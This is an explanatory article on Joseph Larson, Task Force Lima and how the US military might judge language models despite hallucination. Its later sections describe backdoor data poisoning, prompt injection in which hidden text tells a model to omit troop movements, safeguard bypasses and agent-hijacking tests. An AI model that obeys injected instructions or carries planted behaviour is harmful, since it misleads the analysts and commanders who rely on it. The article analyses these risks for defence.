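# Joseph Larson on hallucination, trust and responsible use of large language models in defense

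## Who is Joseph Larson, and what has he said about language models in defense?

Joseph P. Larson III is an American lawyer, Marine Corps reserve officer and technology executive. As a Pentagon official in 2023, he oversaw the creation of Task Force Lima, the US Department of Defense's task force on generative AI. He then worked for the weapons maker Anduril, and since July 2025 he has run the government business of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He has spoken publicly about language models only a handful of times, mostly briefly, first as a buyer of the technology and later as a seller.

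Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content. The most relevant kind here is the large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text so that it can continue or answer text. The basic training teaches a model which words are likely to come next but does not check each sentence against the facts. A model can therefore give an exact figure for a missile's range that no document supports, in the same tone as a correct answer. Specialists call a false or unsupported statement presented as fact a hallucination. In *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare wrote that senior Pentagon officials knew of the problem and that it made the models unsuitable for the battlefield.

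The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had to work out what to do with such systems. The initials also refer to the official who heads it. The office began work in June 2022. The Department of Defense (2023) described its job as speeding up the military's adoption of data, analytics and AI, and providing the infrastructure and policy to go with it. Craig Martell headed the office in 2023, and Larson was his deputy for what the Pentagon calls algorithmic warfare.

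### From Project Maven to OpenAI

Larson began as an antitrust and bankruptcy lawyer at Sidley Austin. He later worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense and intelligence contracts. The Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson* page lists his job there as deployment strategist, while CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists it as head of AI policy and strategy. He may well have held both posts.

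Larson's longest experience of military AI before 2023 came from Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone footage so that software could do the first review of hours of video. He was its deputy chief until 2019, while on active duty, and returned as a civilian to run it in 2021 and 2022. Maven's software also made mistakes, but an analyst who doubted that it had found a truck could check the video frame, while a paragraph from a language model often comes with nothing comparable to check.

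In June 2022 Larson became the first deputy CDAO for algorithmic warfare. He left on 1 February 2024 for Anduril, where he had worked before joining the government, and became its chief of staff. When he announced his departure, the department told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that he had "led the completion of" several accomplishments, including the establishment of Task Force Lima. Larson did not make the formal decision to establish the task force, and other accounts give him a smaller role. ExecutiveBiz's *Joseph Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense's Board as Lead Independent Director*, for example, says he helped establish it.

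### The charter of Task Force Lima

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced the task force on 10 August 2023 in a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Hicks wrote that language models generate content "at a level of detail and apparent coherence" that once required a human author. The word "apparent" is careful, since coherent text can be false. She wanted the department to explore the technology while finding measures to protect against its risks.

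Hicks set the task force five jobs:

- speed up promising generative AI projects;
- bring scattered research efforts together into one community of practice;
- evaluate possible solutions across the whole range of military organization, from doctrine and training to personnel and policy;
- educate the workforce and build a culture of responsible use;
- coordinate with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry.

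The task force could give guidance and make recommendations, but Hicks left the existing policy-making bodies to act on them. She also told the task force to pass its lessons to the department's Responsible AI Working Council. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for the principles, tests and oversight meant to keep its AI lawful, reliable and under human control.

The CDAO was to chair the task force through Larson's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo ran the work under him as mission commander. According to CDAO (2023), Lugo's team drew on the defense secretary's staff, the Joint Staff, the armed services, the intelligence agencies, and experts from industry and academia. It also collected proposed uses from across the federal government. The transcript of CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024) lists Lugo as a division chief in the algorithmic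 warfare group as well, so he worked inside Larson's organization, and both men ranked below Martell.

The Department of Defense quoted Martell and Lugo in its announcement but not Larson. Martell warned of national security risks from "poorly managed training data" and of adversaries who might disrupt the American use of AI. Lugo spoke of gains in intelligence, operational planning and administration, and called responsible implementation the key to managing the risks. Larson may have shared their views, but readers need other sources for his own.

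The task force had an 18-month plan and soon examined more than 180 possible uses, as DefenseScoop reported in *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. The CDAO closed it in December 2024, sixteen months after the charter and ten months after Larson had left. The CDAO's closing report, *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), lists hallucinations among the technical problems that limited where the military could deploy the technology, along with security weaknesses, poor explainability and too few ways to test it.

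### The remarks at Google Cloud Next

About three weeks after the charter, Larson made the task force's case to industry on a panel about AI in the public sector at Google Cloud's Next conference, held in San Francisco from 29 to 31 August 2023. DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima spurs movement in the DOD to understand generative AI* quotes him in a friendly write-up that also quotes a Google marketing director and invites readers to watch the panel. Let's Play Index's *Supercharging the public sector with AI* lists the recording at 42 minutes.

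Larson called generative AI a "technology that leaked from the laboratory". He concluded that the department "needs to move fast" to be ready for a future in which the technology is an ordinary part of work.

Larson said the task force grew out of concern about the "enormous risks of the technology being misapplied, misused and misunderstood" in the department's workflows. He also cited the "potential, but unrealized and unproved, benefits" to a huge organization with many problems that AI might help solve.

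DefenseScoop printed no explanation of the three "mis-" words, so any reading of them is a guess. Hallucination seems to fit "misunderstood" best. An officer who assumes the model looked up its fluent answer has misunderstood the tool, even if he means well and has picked a sensible task for it. Hallucination also leads to misapplication when someone uses a model where one invented figure could do real harm. Misuse sounds more like bad intent or carelessness, and would be a danger even with a model that never made anything up. Larson's mention of workflows suggests that he was thinking more of staff work than of weapons, though the word could cover both.

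Larson's use of "unproved" at a vendor's event was a real concession, and it was accurate. Even at the end of 2024, the CDAO wrote that the opportunities were widespread but would take experimentation and iteration to realize.

He then said the task force aimed to learn how to measure models' performance, better understand the metrics and frameworks for responsible AI, write strategy and guidance around those frameworks, build the infrastructure for managing data, and find the most valuable uses for the technology. Most of this follows Hicks's charter, but he emphasized measurement more than she did. Nobody can call a model good enough for a task without first deciding what to measure. The same need underlies "acceptability conditions", which are measurable requirements that a model must meet before anyone uses it for a given task.

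Larson ended by asking technology companies for advice, "not just in terms of your products" but on what generative AI would mean for the department as a whole. He told the audience that the technology was "taking up a lot of our bandwidth right now". He was asking the sellers to help the buyer understand the risks of what they sold, which is awkward, but it is hard to see who else he could have asked, because the companies had built the models and employed most of the people who knew how they behaved.

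### Why early release upset the usual order

DefenseScoop added, in its own words rather than Larson's, that the rapid adoption of generative AI had disrupted the department's long practice of research, validation, testing and deployment. That disruption could be what he meant by a leak.

Normally, researchers develop a technology, the department establishes that it works for a military purpose, and testers try it under realistic conditions before troops get it. A failure at any stage can stop the process, and if a radar fails its tests, no one in the field depends on it yet.

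With ChatGPT, the last stage came first, because OpenAI released it to the public in 2022 and anyone with a browser could use it, including soldiers and Pentagon civilians. The department had not commissioned the research and did not control the training data. It could refuse to buy the product, but its staff would still know about it. The CDAO was still dealing with the consequences at the end of 2024, when it worried that employees might disclose sensitive information by typing it into commercial services. It responded by offering them secured alternatives more quickly, including two experimental government chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT.

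Language models were also hard to test. A radar has a specification to test against, whereas a language model will attempt almost any request, and its developer may replace it with a new version within months. In response, the CDAO put test and evaluation teams inside the pilot projects so that testing would continue during use. This is a reasonable adjustment, but it gives up some of the protection of testing before use, because people rely on the system while testers are still finding out where it fails.

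"Leaked" is a fair description of how the matter looked from inside the Pentagon, but it is a slightly odd word for what happened, since the company that now employs Larson launched the product deliberately.

### What he has said since

Larson's later public statements run as follows.

- 2023, The AI Conference, as a Pentagon official. Larson held a fireside chat with Brian Raymond, the head of the data company Unstructured, about what the Pentagon had learned from its earlier work on AI and machine learning. The AI Conference's *Joe Larson* page has the title and a video listing but no transcript.
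- 9 April 2024, the podcast *All Quiet*, for Anduril. The subject was algorithmic warfare and the tension between fast technology and slow policy. In text there is only the host's description, in Second Front's *Ep 48. Frontiers of Conflict* (2024), which does not mention language models.
- 2025, a Billington cybersecurity event, for OpenAI. These remarks bear on how adversaries could exploit the military's use of language models.
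- Undated, an interview with Credo AI, a company that sells software for AI governance, for OpenAI. Larson argued for "justified confidence" in place of trust. Credo AI's *AI Trust Interview with Joe Larson* gives the host's summary in writing, not his answers.
- February 2026, keynote at the GovCon Executive Leadership Summit, for OpenAI. "You can't just slap these into sensitive public sector domains," he told an audience of government contractors, as quoted in GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Executive*.
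- 21 July 2026, a statement on joining the board of Arkenstone Defense, which helps commercial firms meet the requirements for selling to the government. The date comes from Intelligence Community News' *Arkenstone names Joseph Larson as lead independent board director*. Too many companies, Larson said, "underestimate what it takes to become a trusted government supplier". The trust he had in mind was trust in a company, not in a model's output.
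- 31 August 2026, a press statement for OpenAI on the launch of ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT for the military's unclassified work. Larson promised "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions", in the version that appears in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

The last of these, the promise of "meaningful human judgment", is weak evidence of what Larson personally thinks, because he tied it to his company's national security principles and the phrase appears word for word in OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*. Larson's statement also said that ChatGPT "will make unclassified work throughout the Department more efficient", a line quoted in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Three years earlier he had called such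 benefits unproved. Evidence gathered since then may have persuaded him, or the change may reflect his new job. The statement offers no figures either way.

Larson does not use the word "hallucination" in DefenseScoop's coverage of Google Cloud Next, the published quotations from his 2026 keynote, or the ChatGPT Mil statement. The closest he came was in the keynote, where he spoke of "reliability challenges" that nobody could solve "in the abstract". He may have used the word in the 2023 fireside chat or on the podcast, but the written descriptions are too short to tell. Lugo, who worked under Larson, did use it. In late 2023 he named hallucinations as something the task force was exploring and said, according to GovCon Wire's *A Look Into Task Force Lima, the DOD's Dedicated Generative AI Team*, that his team was assessing how the department could measure, bypass and combat them. He had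 already told DefenseScoop that the task force was concentrating on "low-risk mission areas". Larson probably agreed with Lugo about this, given their working relationship, but these statements are Lugo's.

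## How can the military decide when an unreliable model is good enough to use?

Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024) reports that Martell told a House subcommittee in March 2024, shortly before he left the CDAO, that "hallucination hasn't gone away yet" and that, according to some research, it never would. Models have improved a good deal since then, but even the best still present some falsehoods as fact. The military can't count on developers to eliminate hallucination soon, so it has to work out which tasks can tolerate the errors and who will catch them.

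### Why models hallucinate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Georgia Tech and OpenAI, Larson's present employer, explains hallucination in detail. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, the basic training on text, models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but they can't work out a birthday that appeared in the text once or never, because birthdays follow no pattern.

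Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. They show that a model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice its error rate at sorting, and that models sort poorly when the facts follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after this stage.

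Many military details are probably like birthdays in this respect. The range of a famous missile appears many times in public text, but the depth of a minor harbor may appear only once.

In the second stage, developers turn the model into an assistant and could teach it to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They also claim that the pursuit of high scores on such tests keeps models hallucinating, which is plausible but harder to prove than the arithmetic.

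Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is three points at a target of 75% and nine at 90%. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid it entirely by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. But few people would want such a limited program as a staff assistant.

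### How often they do it

Measured hallucination rates vary widely with the kind of question. When models work from supplied documents, the case closest to ordinary staff work, the rates in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) range from about 6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 21% for Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model.

Models hallucinate more often in long conversations on hard subjects. The *HalluHard* (2026) benchmark has 950 opening questions in law, research, medicine and coding, each followed by further turns in which an early mistake can carry into later answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, and some probably do better.

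The best evidence of progress comes from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that asks models difficult factual questions and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero in November 2025, so they were wrong almost as often as right. The top score on the harder question set in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is 54 out of 100.

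Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% on the same test, the lowest of any mentioned here. The firm calculates this rate by dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. No model answered more than 68% of the questions correctly, so Argon answered wrongly or declined at least 32%. Its wrong answers therefore make up between about 1.3% and 4% of all the questions. This is a good result on questions chosen to be hard, but it is still more than a thousand times the error rate that Martell wanted for some uses.

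### From an error rate to a decision

The phrase "acceptability conditions" is Martell's; Larson's published remarks on measuring models were more general. On 11 August 2023, the day after Hicks announced the task force, Martell told hackers at the DEF CON security conference that he needed them to find out how language models break. According to an account carried by OODA Loop, he said that without that knowledge "we can't get clear on the acceptability conditions", and the department could not push industry to build the right thing.

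William Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, later proposed a more structured approach in *Maturity Model Opening Remarks* (2024). The department would list the capabilities a use requires, judge how far success depends on each one, and then assess the model against that need. Together with Martell's examples, this suggests a six-step procedure, applied below to a tool that summarizes an officer's email. The harm in step 2 is Lugo's example, from Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’*, and the rest is illustrative.

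1. Name the task: summarize one officer's email each morning.
2. Name the harm that an error would do: the summary leaves out the message ordering the officer to a meeting with the boss.
3. Choose a metric: the share of messages requiring action that the summary omits.
4. Set a threshold: no more than one omission in 1,000 such messages.
5. Test: run the tool on real mailboxes and compare its summaries with lists made by people who read every message.
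6. Decide: allow the tool, allow it with a check, or refuse it.

A summary could omit Lugo's message and still contain nothing false, so the omission is not a hallucination. A team that started by measuring hallucinations would pass the tool and miss the fault that mattered, which is a good reason to identify the harm before choosing the metric.

The metric can also be unreliable. Streilein's team tried SelfCheckGPT, which asks a model the same question repeatedly and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of hallucination, and then had subject experts grade the answers for accuracy. One version of the automatic score had only a minimal relationship with the experts' grades, and another had none. The slides describe these as initial results, and the method had shown promise elsewhere. But it can miss a false answer that the model repeats every time.

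Martell's threshold depended on how the model would be used. In Defense One's *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force*, he said he was comfortable with a model writing the first draft of a document. He would edit the draft and take full responsibility for it before passing it up, "because my career is on the line". He ruled out "anything kinetic", meaning anything to do with lethal weapons. At DEF CON he said he wanted "five nines", or 99.999% correct answers, from a model that tells a soldier in the field how to set up new equipment, because a false instruction to connect one part to another might cause an explosion.

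The same model, with the same error rate, might produce both the draft and the setup instructions. The writer knows the subject and has time to check the draft, whereas the soldier lacks both the knowledge and the time and acts on the instructions at once.

The formula from Kalai and colleagues can help judge whether five nines, or 99.999% confidence, is a reasonable demand. That target corresponds to a penalty of 99,999 points for a wrong answer, against one point for a right one, so it makes sense if a wrong answer does roughly 100,000 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That ratio is plausible when a mistake could cause an explosion, but not when the model is drafting a memo.

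Martell's figure is also very hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that a model errs less than once in 100,000 answers, testers would need about 300,000 correct answers in a row, and someone would have to know the correct answer to every question. The developer might well replace the model before they finished. Martell probably meant the figure more as "almost never" than as a specification.

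### What Task Force Lima built

The task force began by collecting proposed uses. The list had grown from about 180 to nearly 230 by late March 2024, when Lugo told CSIS that contributors ranged from junior enlisted troops to Strategic Command. Streilein thought the most promising uses were in the back office, such as filling in forms and summarizing documents. He also favored uses in intelligence analysis, where analysts already double-check unreliable information.

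Lugo estimated that about 60% of the proposals asked only for a chatbot, Nextgov reported. That makes it harder to set acceptability conditions, because a chatbot has no single task. An officer may use it both to polish a paragraph and to ask about fuel consumption, and an error rate that is harmless in editing could strand vehicles in fuel planning.

To match models with tasks, the CDAO began work on a "maturity model" based on the scale for self-driving cars, which runs from level 0, where the human does everything, to level 5, where the car never needs help. Industry submitted more than 35 proposals. Streilein, who wanted to show people that "the LLM is not an oracle", said in Breaking Defense that version 1.0 would contain a five-level rubric for how far a model handles accuracy and completeness by itself, datasets for comparing models, and a process for bringing a model into a workflow.

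Martell told Congress that companies had claimed level five but that the technology was at level three, with a few doing some level-four work. An overall grade like that is of limited use for a language model, which might deserve a four for grammar and a one for harbor depths, whereas a car only has to drive. The approach in Streilein's slides is better because it fits the levels to individual uses and requires much more confidence for firing munitions than for planning.

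Streilein promised version 1.0 for the end of June 2024. In its closing summary that December, the CDAO did not mention the maturity model or give an error threshold for any task. It wrote that the technology "will never be perfect", that leaders should deploy it only where it is well suited, and that users must understand its limits before they rely on it for anything critical to safety or security. It recommended plain-language guidance for users. It advised the department to rely on commercial developers for improvements and to spend its own research money only where their products fell short of military needs.

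This is sensible advice, but it leaves each leader to decide what "well suited" means, which acceptability conditions were supposed to define. Martell seems to have known the work was unfinished. In Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024), he said he wished his office had "gotten further" on measuring the value of models over time, and called this the biggest task for his successor, Radha Plumb.

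The department had no thresholds, but it did have a rule about responsibility. Within 30 days of its creation, the task force issued interim guidance under which, as Lugo told CSIS, "a human is always accountable". An officer who signs a report containing a model's error cannot blame Google or OpenAI. Officers therefore have a strong reason to check the model's output, but the rule does not establish that they are able to do so.

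### Can a person catch the errors?

Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 2% of them, or 20, contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad summaries stops 16 and lets 4 through, for an error rate of 0.4% after review. To bring the rate down to one in 100,000, Martell's five nines, the reviewer would have to catch 99.95% of them. Five reviewers in a row who each caught 80% would also get there if their misses were independent, but they probably would not be, because a plausible falsehood that fools one officer is likely to fool the next.

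Martell doubted that even one summary was easy to check. He said at DEF CON that people are "duped by fluency" and often turn to a model on subjects where they lack expertise, so checking its answer takes a lot of mental effort. He told Congress that he was "totally on board" if users had an easy way to check the output, and very uncomfortable if they did not. He thought models would be most useful to experts and dangerous as a replacement for them. Representative Matt Gaetz replied that he saw many novices performing like experts with these models. Both may be right, since a novice can produce expert-looking work most of the time and still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

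In a presentation included with Streilein's slides, Blair Johnson of Georgia Tech compared rough estimates of the time a person needs to do a task by hand and the time needed to generate an answer and verify it. The last column below follows from his assumption that the user keeps generating answers until one is acceptable.

| Task | By hand | Model's time | Checking | Share of answers that must be acceptable to save any time |
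|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short computer script | 5 minutes | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 11% |
| Summary of a 10-page document | 45 minutes | 20 seconds | 30 minutes | 67% |
| List of details from a case note | 34 seconds | 3 seconds | 34 seconds | Saves no time at any rate |

Summaries look fairly poor here, although Streilein found them among the most promising uses. An officer who checks the summary properly saves less than 15 minutes out of 45, even if the first attempt is acceptable, while one who skips the check saves nearly all 45. Most of the apparent gain in productivity therefore comes from not verifying, and a busy staff will be tempted every day to skip the check.

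Johnson warned that he had little data and that it came from fairly skilled people. He expected less skilled people to save more time, because they take much longer to do the task unaided. Martell least wanted to rely on these same people to check the model's output, so a unit that gives the tool to those who save the most time may be giving it to those who will miss the most errors.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects more basically that keeping a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation", in a passage quoted by the institute, because a person could not sift through the thousands of data points behind some of a model's conclusions. Her objection is much weaker when a model writes a 10-page summary, which a patient officer can compare with the original, but very strong when it reads a month of intercepted messages and reports that an enemy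 unit is preparing to move. By Martell's test, the department should refuse the second use unless someone finds a practical way to check it.

Even when people can check a model's output, they may stop checking it well. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. People often trust a generally reliable system even when they know it sometimes fails. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because frequent failures keep people alert.

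The illustration above shows how this could happen. Suppose a better model makes errors in only 0.5% of summaries, and the reviewer, who now rarely finds an error, catches only 20% of them. Of the 5 bad summaries in every 1,000, 4 still get through, the same number as before. These figures are invented, and Pfaff offers no measurements of officers checking language models, so the real drop in vigilance could be much smaller. An acceptability test needs to cover the reviewer as well as the model. The department could measure reviewers' vigilance by planting known errors in routine summaries and counting how many they catch.

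A common response to these worries is to train users. The CDAO recommended raising AI literacy across the force, which should at least correct the belief that the model looks up its answers. Training seems less likely to help a tired officer with 30 minutes of checking to do, and the CDAO gave no evidence of how many more errors trained users catch.

Another approach is to show the model's sources, which looks more promising because it directly reduces the work of checking. In a military experiment in March 2024, logistics staff had to recommend a way to move supplies under time pressure, some with a generative AI tool that displayed its sources and others without one. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the experiment, told CSIS that he saw value in using AI to find information and to write first drafts that a human then edits. He gave no figures for speed or accuracy, so his account is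 encouraging but limited evidence.

Visible sources do not guarantee a true answer either. In *HalluHard*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases even with web search. A Stanford study, described by Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, found that the newest models almost never invent references, although they flatter their users more. Having fewer invented references is progress, but it also removes an easy warning sign. A reviewer can spot a nonexistent document in seconds, but has to read a real one to find out that it does not support the claim.

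### Tests on military questions

In a 2025 thesis at Air University, the US Air Force's center for professional education, Andrew Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political objectives in past wars. ChatGPT's answers matched those of a human research team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek's in 53%, according to Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*. Keith concluded that decision-makers could not blindly trust such models for high-level strategic analysis.

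The conclusion is reasonable, but the 40% of cases in which ChatGPT disagreed are not all clear errors like a wrong birthday. Historians argue about why states went to war, and a second human team might also have disagreed with the first in many cases. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to model error.

Perry (2026), an Air Force officer, took a broader approach in *Trust but Verify*, weighting existing measures of trustworthiness by their importance in war. He gave the highest weight, 1.5, to factual knowledge and to accuracy under misleading prompts, 1.4 to avoiding hallucination, and only 0.8 to privacy, arguing that secure networks already protect military data. Models from OpenAI and Meta scored best. However, he ran no tests of his own, and his scores date from 2024 and cover long-outdated models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. His weights may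 remain useful even though the ranking is out of date. But a ranking shows only which model is better, and the best one available might still be unfit for a particular task.

Pfaff doubts that reliability is the right test for some of the most important military uses. It works for tasks with a correct answer, such as identifying a vehicle or summarizing a report, but works poorly for a plan or a prediction of what the enemy intends. A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. He proposes that commanders instead judge the "fit" of the whole arrangement of people and machines, meaning whether it represents the situation intelligibly, produces plausible explanations, and corrects itself as events unfold.

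Pfaff is right that nobody can give a war plan an error rate. But it is hard to set a threshold for "fit", and a commander who must approve or refuse a tool before a campaign cannot wait to see how well it adapts. Plans also contain many ordinary facts, such as road capacities, fuel requirements and unit locations. A model can get any of these wrong, and the staff can check them before anyone debates the strategy.

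## How could adversaries exploit the military's use of language models?

A language model may invent the depth of a harbor by accident, but an adversary can cause harm on purpose. It could use language models against the United States, for instance to write propaganda or break into computer networks. It could also interfere with the models that the American military uses, so that they mislead their users, leak secrets or carry out the enemy's instructions. These dangers call for different defenses. If the Pentagon banned chatbots, adversaries could no longer interfere with its chatbots, but they could still use their own models to write propaganda.

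### Who warned of what

At a conference in Baltimore in May 2023, three months before the task force existed, Martell said that generative AI had him "scared to death". According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI* (2023), he called ChatGPT a "perfect tool for disinformation" because it writes so fluently that people believe it even when it is wrong. He said the country had no tools to detect such text and was "behind in that fight". Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* (2023) adds that he urged the software vendors in the room to work on detecting generated text, not just sell tools that produce it.

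In the Department of Defense's August 2023 announcement of Task Force Lima, Martell warned that adversaries might use the technology themselves and try to disrupt the department's use of it.

In the charter, Hicks asked for "proper protection measures" but did not mention adversaries. In its closing summary, the CDAO warned that the cybersecurity problems of generative AI change faster than the department's process for approving software on its networks, but it did not describe how an enemy might exploit them. Larson's word "misused" in 2023 could cover hostile use, but he named no adversary in his published remarks at Google Cloud Next. He came closer to discussing the danger of interference in 2025, when he spoke about AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

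### Adversaries as users

There is now some evidence for Martell's fear. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes "cyber special operations" in China that combine online manipulation with offline coercion against dissidents at home and critics and senior officials abroad. This shows that the campaigns exist, but not that they change anyone's mind. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) mentions a wave of "seemingly AI-assisted" attacks on American water systems. The word "seemingly" is fair because victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the attacker's code.

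An exercise in September 2025 illustrates the speed involved. The Virginia National Guard and local utilities defended networks against an AI attacker, whose traffic the organizers left unencrypted so the defenders could watch it. The defenders were still "absolutely defeated," Andre Slonopas, a Guard member and former Army cyber officer, told Defense News. This is one person's account of a single exercise, and it includes no figures.

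Developers try to prevent such uses by training models to refuse harmful requests and by monitoring accounts. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Alvaro Velasquez, a program manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told an industry symposium that work he funded could "completely bypass" these safeguards. They have since improved in at least one area. From May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that, by the end of the testing, finding a general way around the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably lose their account.

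The Pentagon still relies on AI companies to guard their models against exploitation. In *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, Stassis (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who wanted the companies to be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models.

### Interference with the military's own models

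An enemy could plant text that a developer later collects as training data. This might give the model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under conditions the enemy has chosen. The model could then pass every ordinary test but fail on the one subject the enemy cares about.

Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of corrupted documents rather than their share of the training data. They compromised models of several sizes about equally with 250 documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Developers used to take some comfort from the size of their datasets, because corrupting even a small percentage would require an enormous amount of text. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable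 numbers that a model learns), which is small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to the models the Pentagon buys.

The planted text also has to get past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows text that outsiders place on web pages they do not own, from the page through the filters to the finished model, and concludes that it can get through. The department can't do much about this directly, because it does not control what commercial developers collect. It does control its own training data, but an enemy might target that too, as a specialist warned in Breaking Defense.

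Adversaries can also attack a model already in use by hiding instructions in the text it reads, a technique called prompt injection. A language model receives its orders and its source material as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. If an analyst asks for a summary of a foreign document, and a passage in it tells the model to leave out the troop movements, the model may do so. Liav Caspi, a former member of Israel's military cyber unit, compared prompt injection in Defense News to "having a spy in your ranks". A paper on military uses from Wharton's Mack Institute distinguishes it from hallucination because the model is confusing data with instructions.

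Leaks can happen without any attack on the model. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024), Lugo explained how a model might combine harmless facts into a secret, and mentioned operational details and maintenance manuals. As a hypothetical example, three unclassified documents might mention a maintenance schedule, a road closure and a request for fuel, and together reveal where a unit will be and when. Human analysts have always been able to do this, but a model does it faster and across far more material. Lugo also pointed out that nobody could be sure whether the resulting secret was real, so hallucination gives a little protection, though less as models improve.

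Lugo called a classification guide one of the deliverables he needed before he could claim "mission complete". The CDAO did not mention the guide in its closing summary ten months later, and recommended more research on the problem.

### Copying through the front door

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without access to a military system. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argued that this threatens the whole American lead, because the Pentagon's best systems rest on commercial models, which give it an advantage only while American companies are ahead. He wrote that rivals can catch up by distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher", and that they can get those answers from the teacher's public version. He added that American limits on chip exports do not stop distillation, because it takes much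 less computing power than training a model from scratch.

Elbaum claims that distillation is "a major driver" of the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. He cites Stanford's *AI Index*, which puts the gap between the top models on one leaderboard at 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023. This trend isn't enough to support his claim, because Chinese laboratories also have good researchers and methods of their own.

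He also cites a 2023 Stanford project that he says reproduced the behavior of Meta's Llama model for $600, when the original cost $82,000 to train. This comparison overstates the saving, because the $600 came on top of the $82,000. The Stanford team started with the trained Llama model and used answers from an OpenAI model to teach it to follow instructions. A rival such as China, which already has several decent models, could still improve them cheaply in this way.

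The harm from copying falls mostly under the first danger. OpenAI can ban an account that uses ChatGPT to plan an attack, but it can't shut down a copy running on a Chinese server. Refusing to use language models would not protect the Pentagon, because the risk comes from their public release.

Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaisons inside the companies and arrange exclusive access to breakthrough models for a period before their public release. This would give the military a temporary lead, if the companies accepted the lost sales. He also wants the department to refine its models quickly with fresh data from the theater of operations, using automated safety checks. This remedy for copying could make poisoning easier, because an enemy has the best chance of planting false information there.

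### Why ordinary tests miss deception

Acceptability conditions depend on an error rate, which applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose a tool that summarizes email fails on 10 of 100,000 ordinary messages. An enemy who finds a message that makes it fail 80% of the time will send that message, and the 0.01% error rate doesn't reflect that risk. The enemy can also choose the subject, day and victim, whereas hallucinations are not aimed at anyone and many concern trivial matters.

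The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. Its staff tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting hidden instructions. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with British colleagues to develop new attacks tailored to the model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had kept aside.

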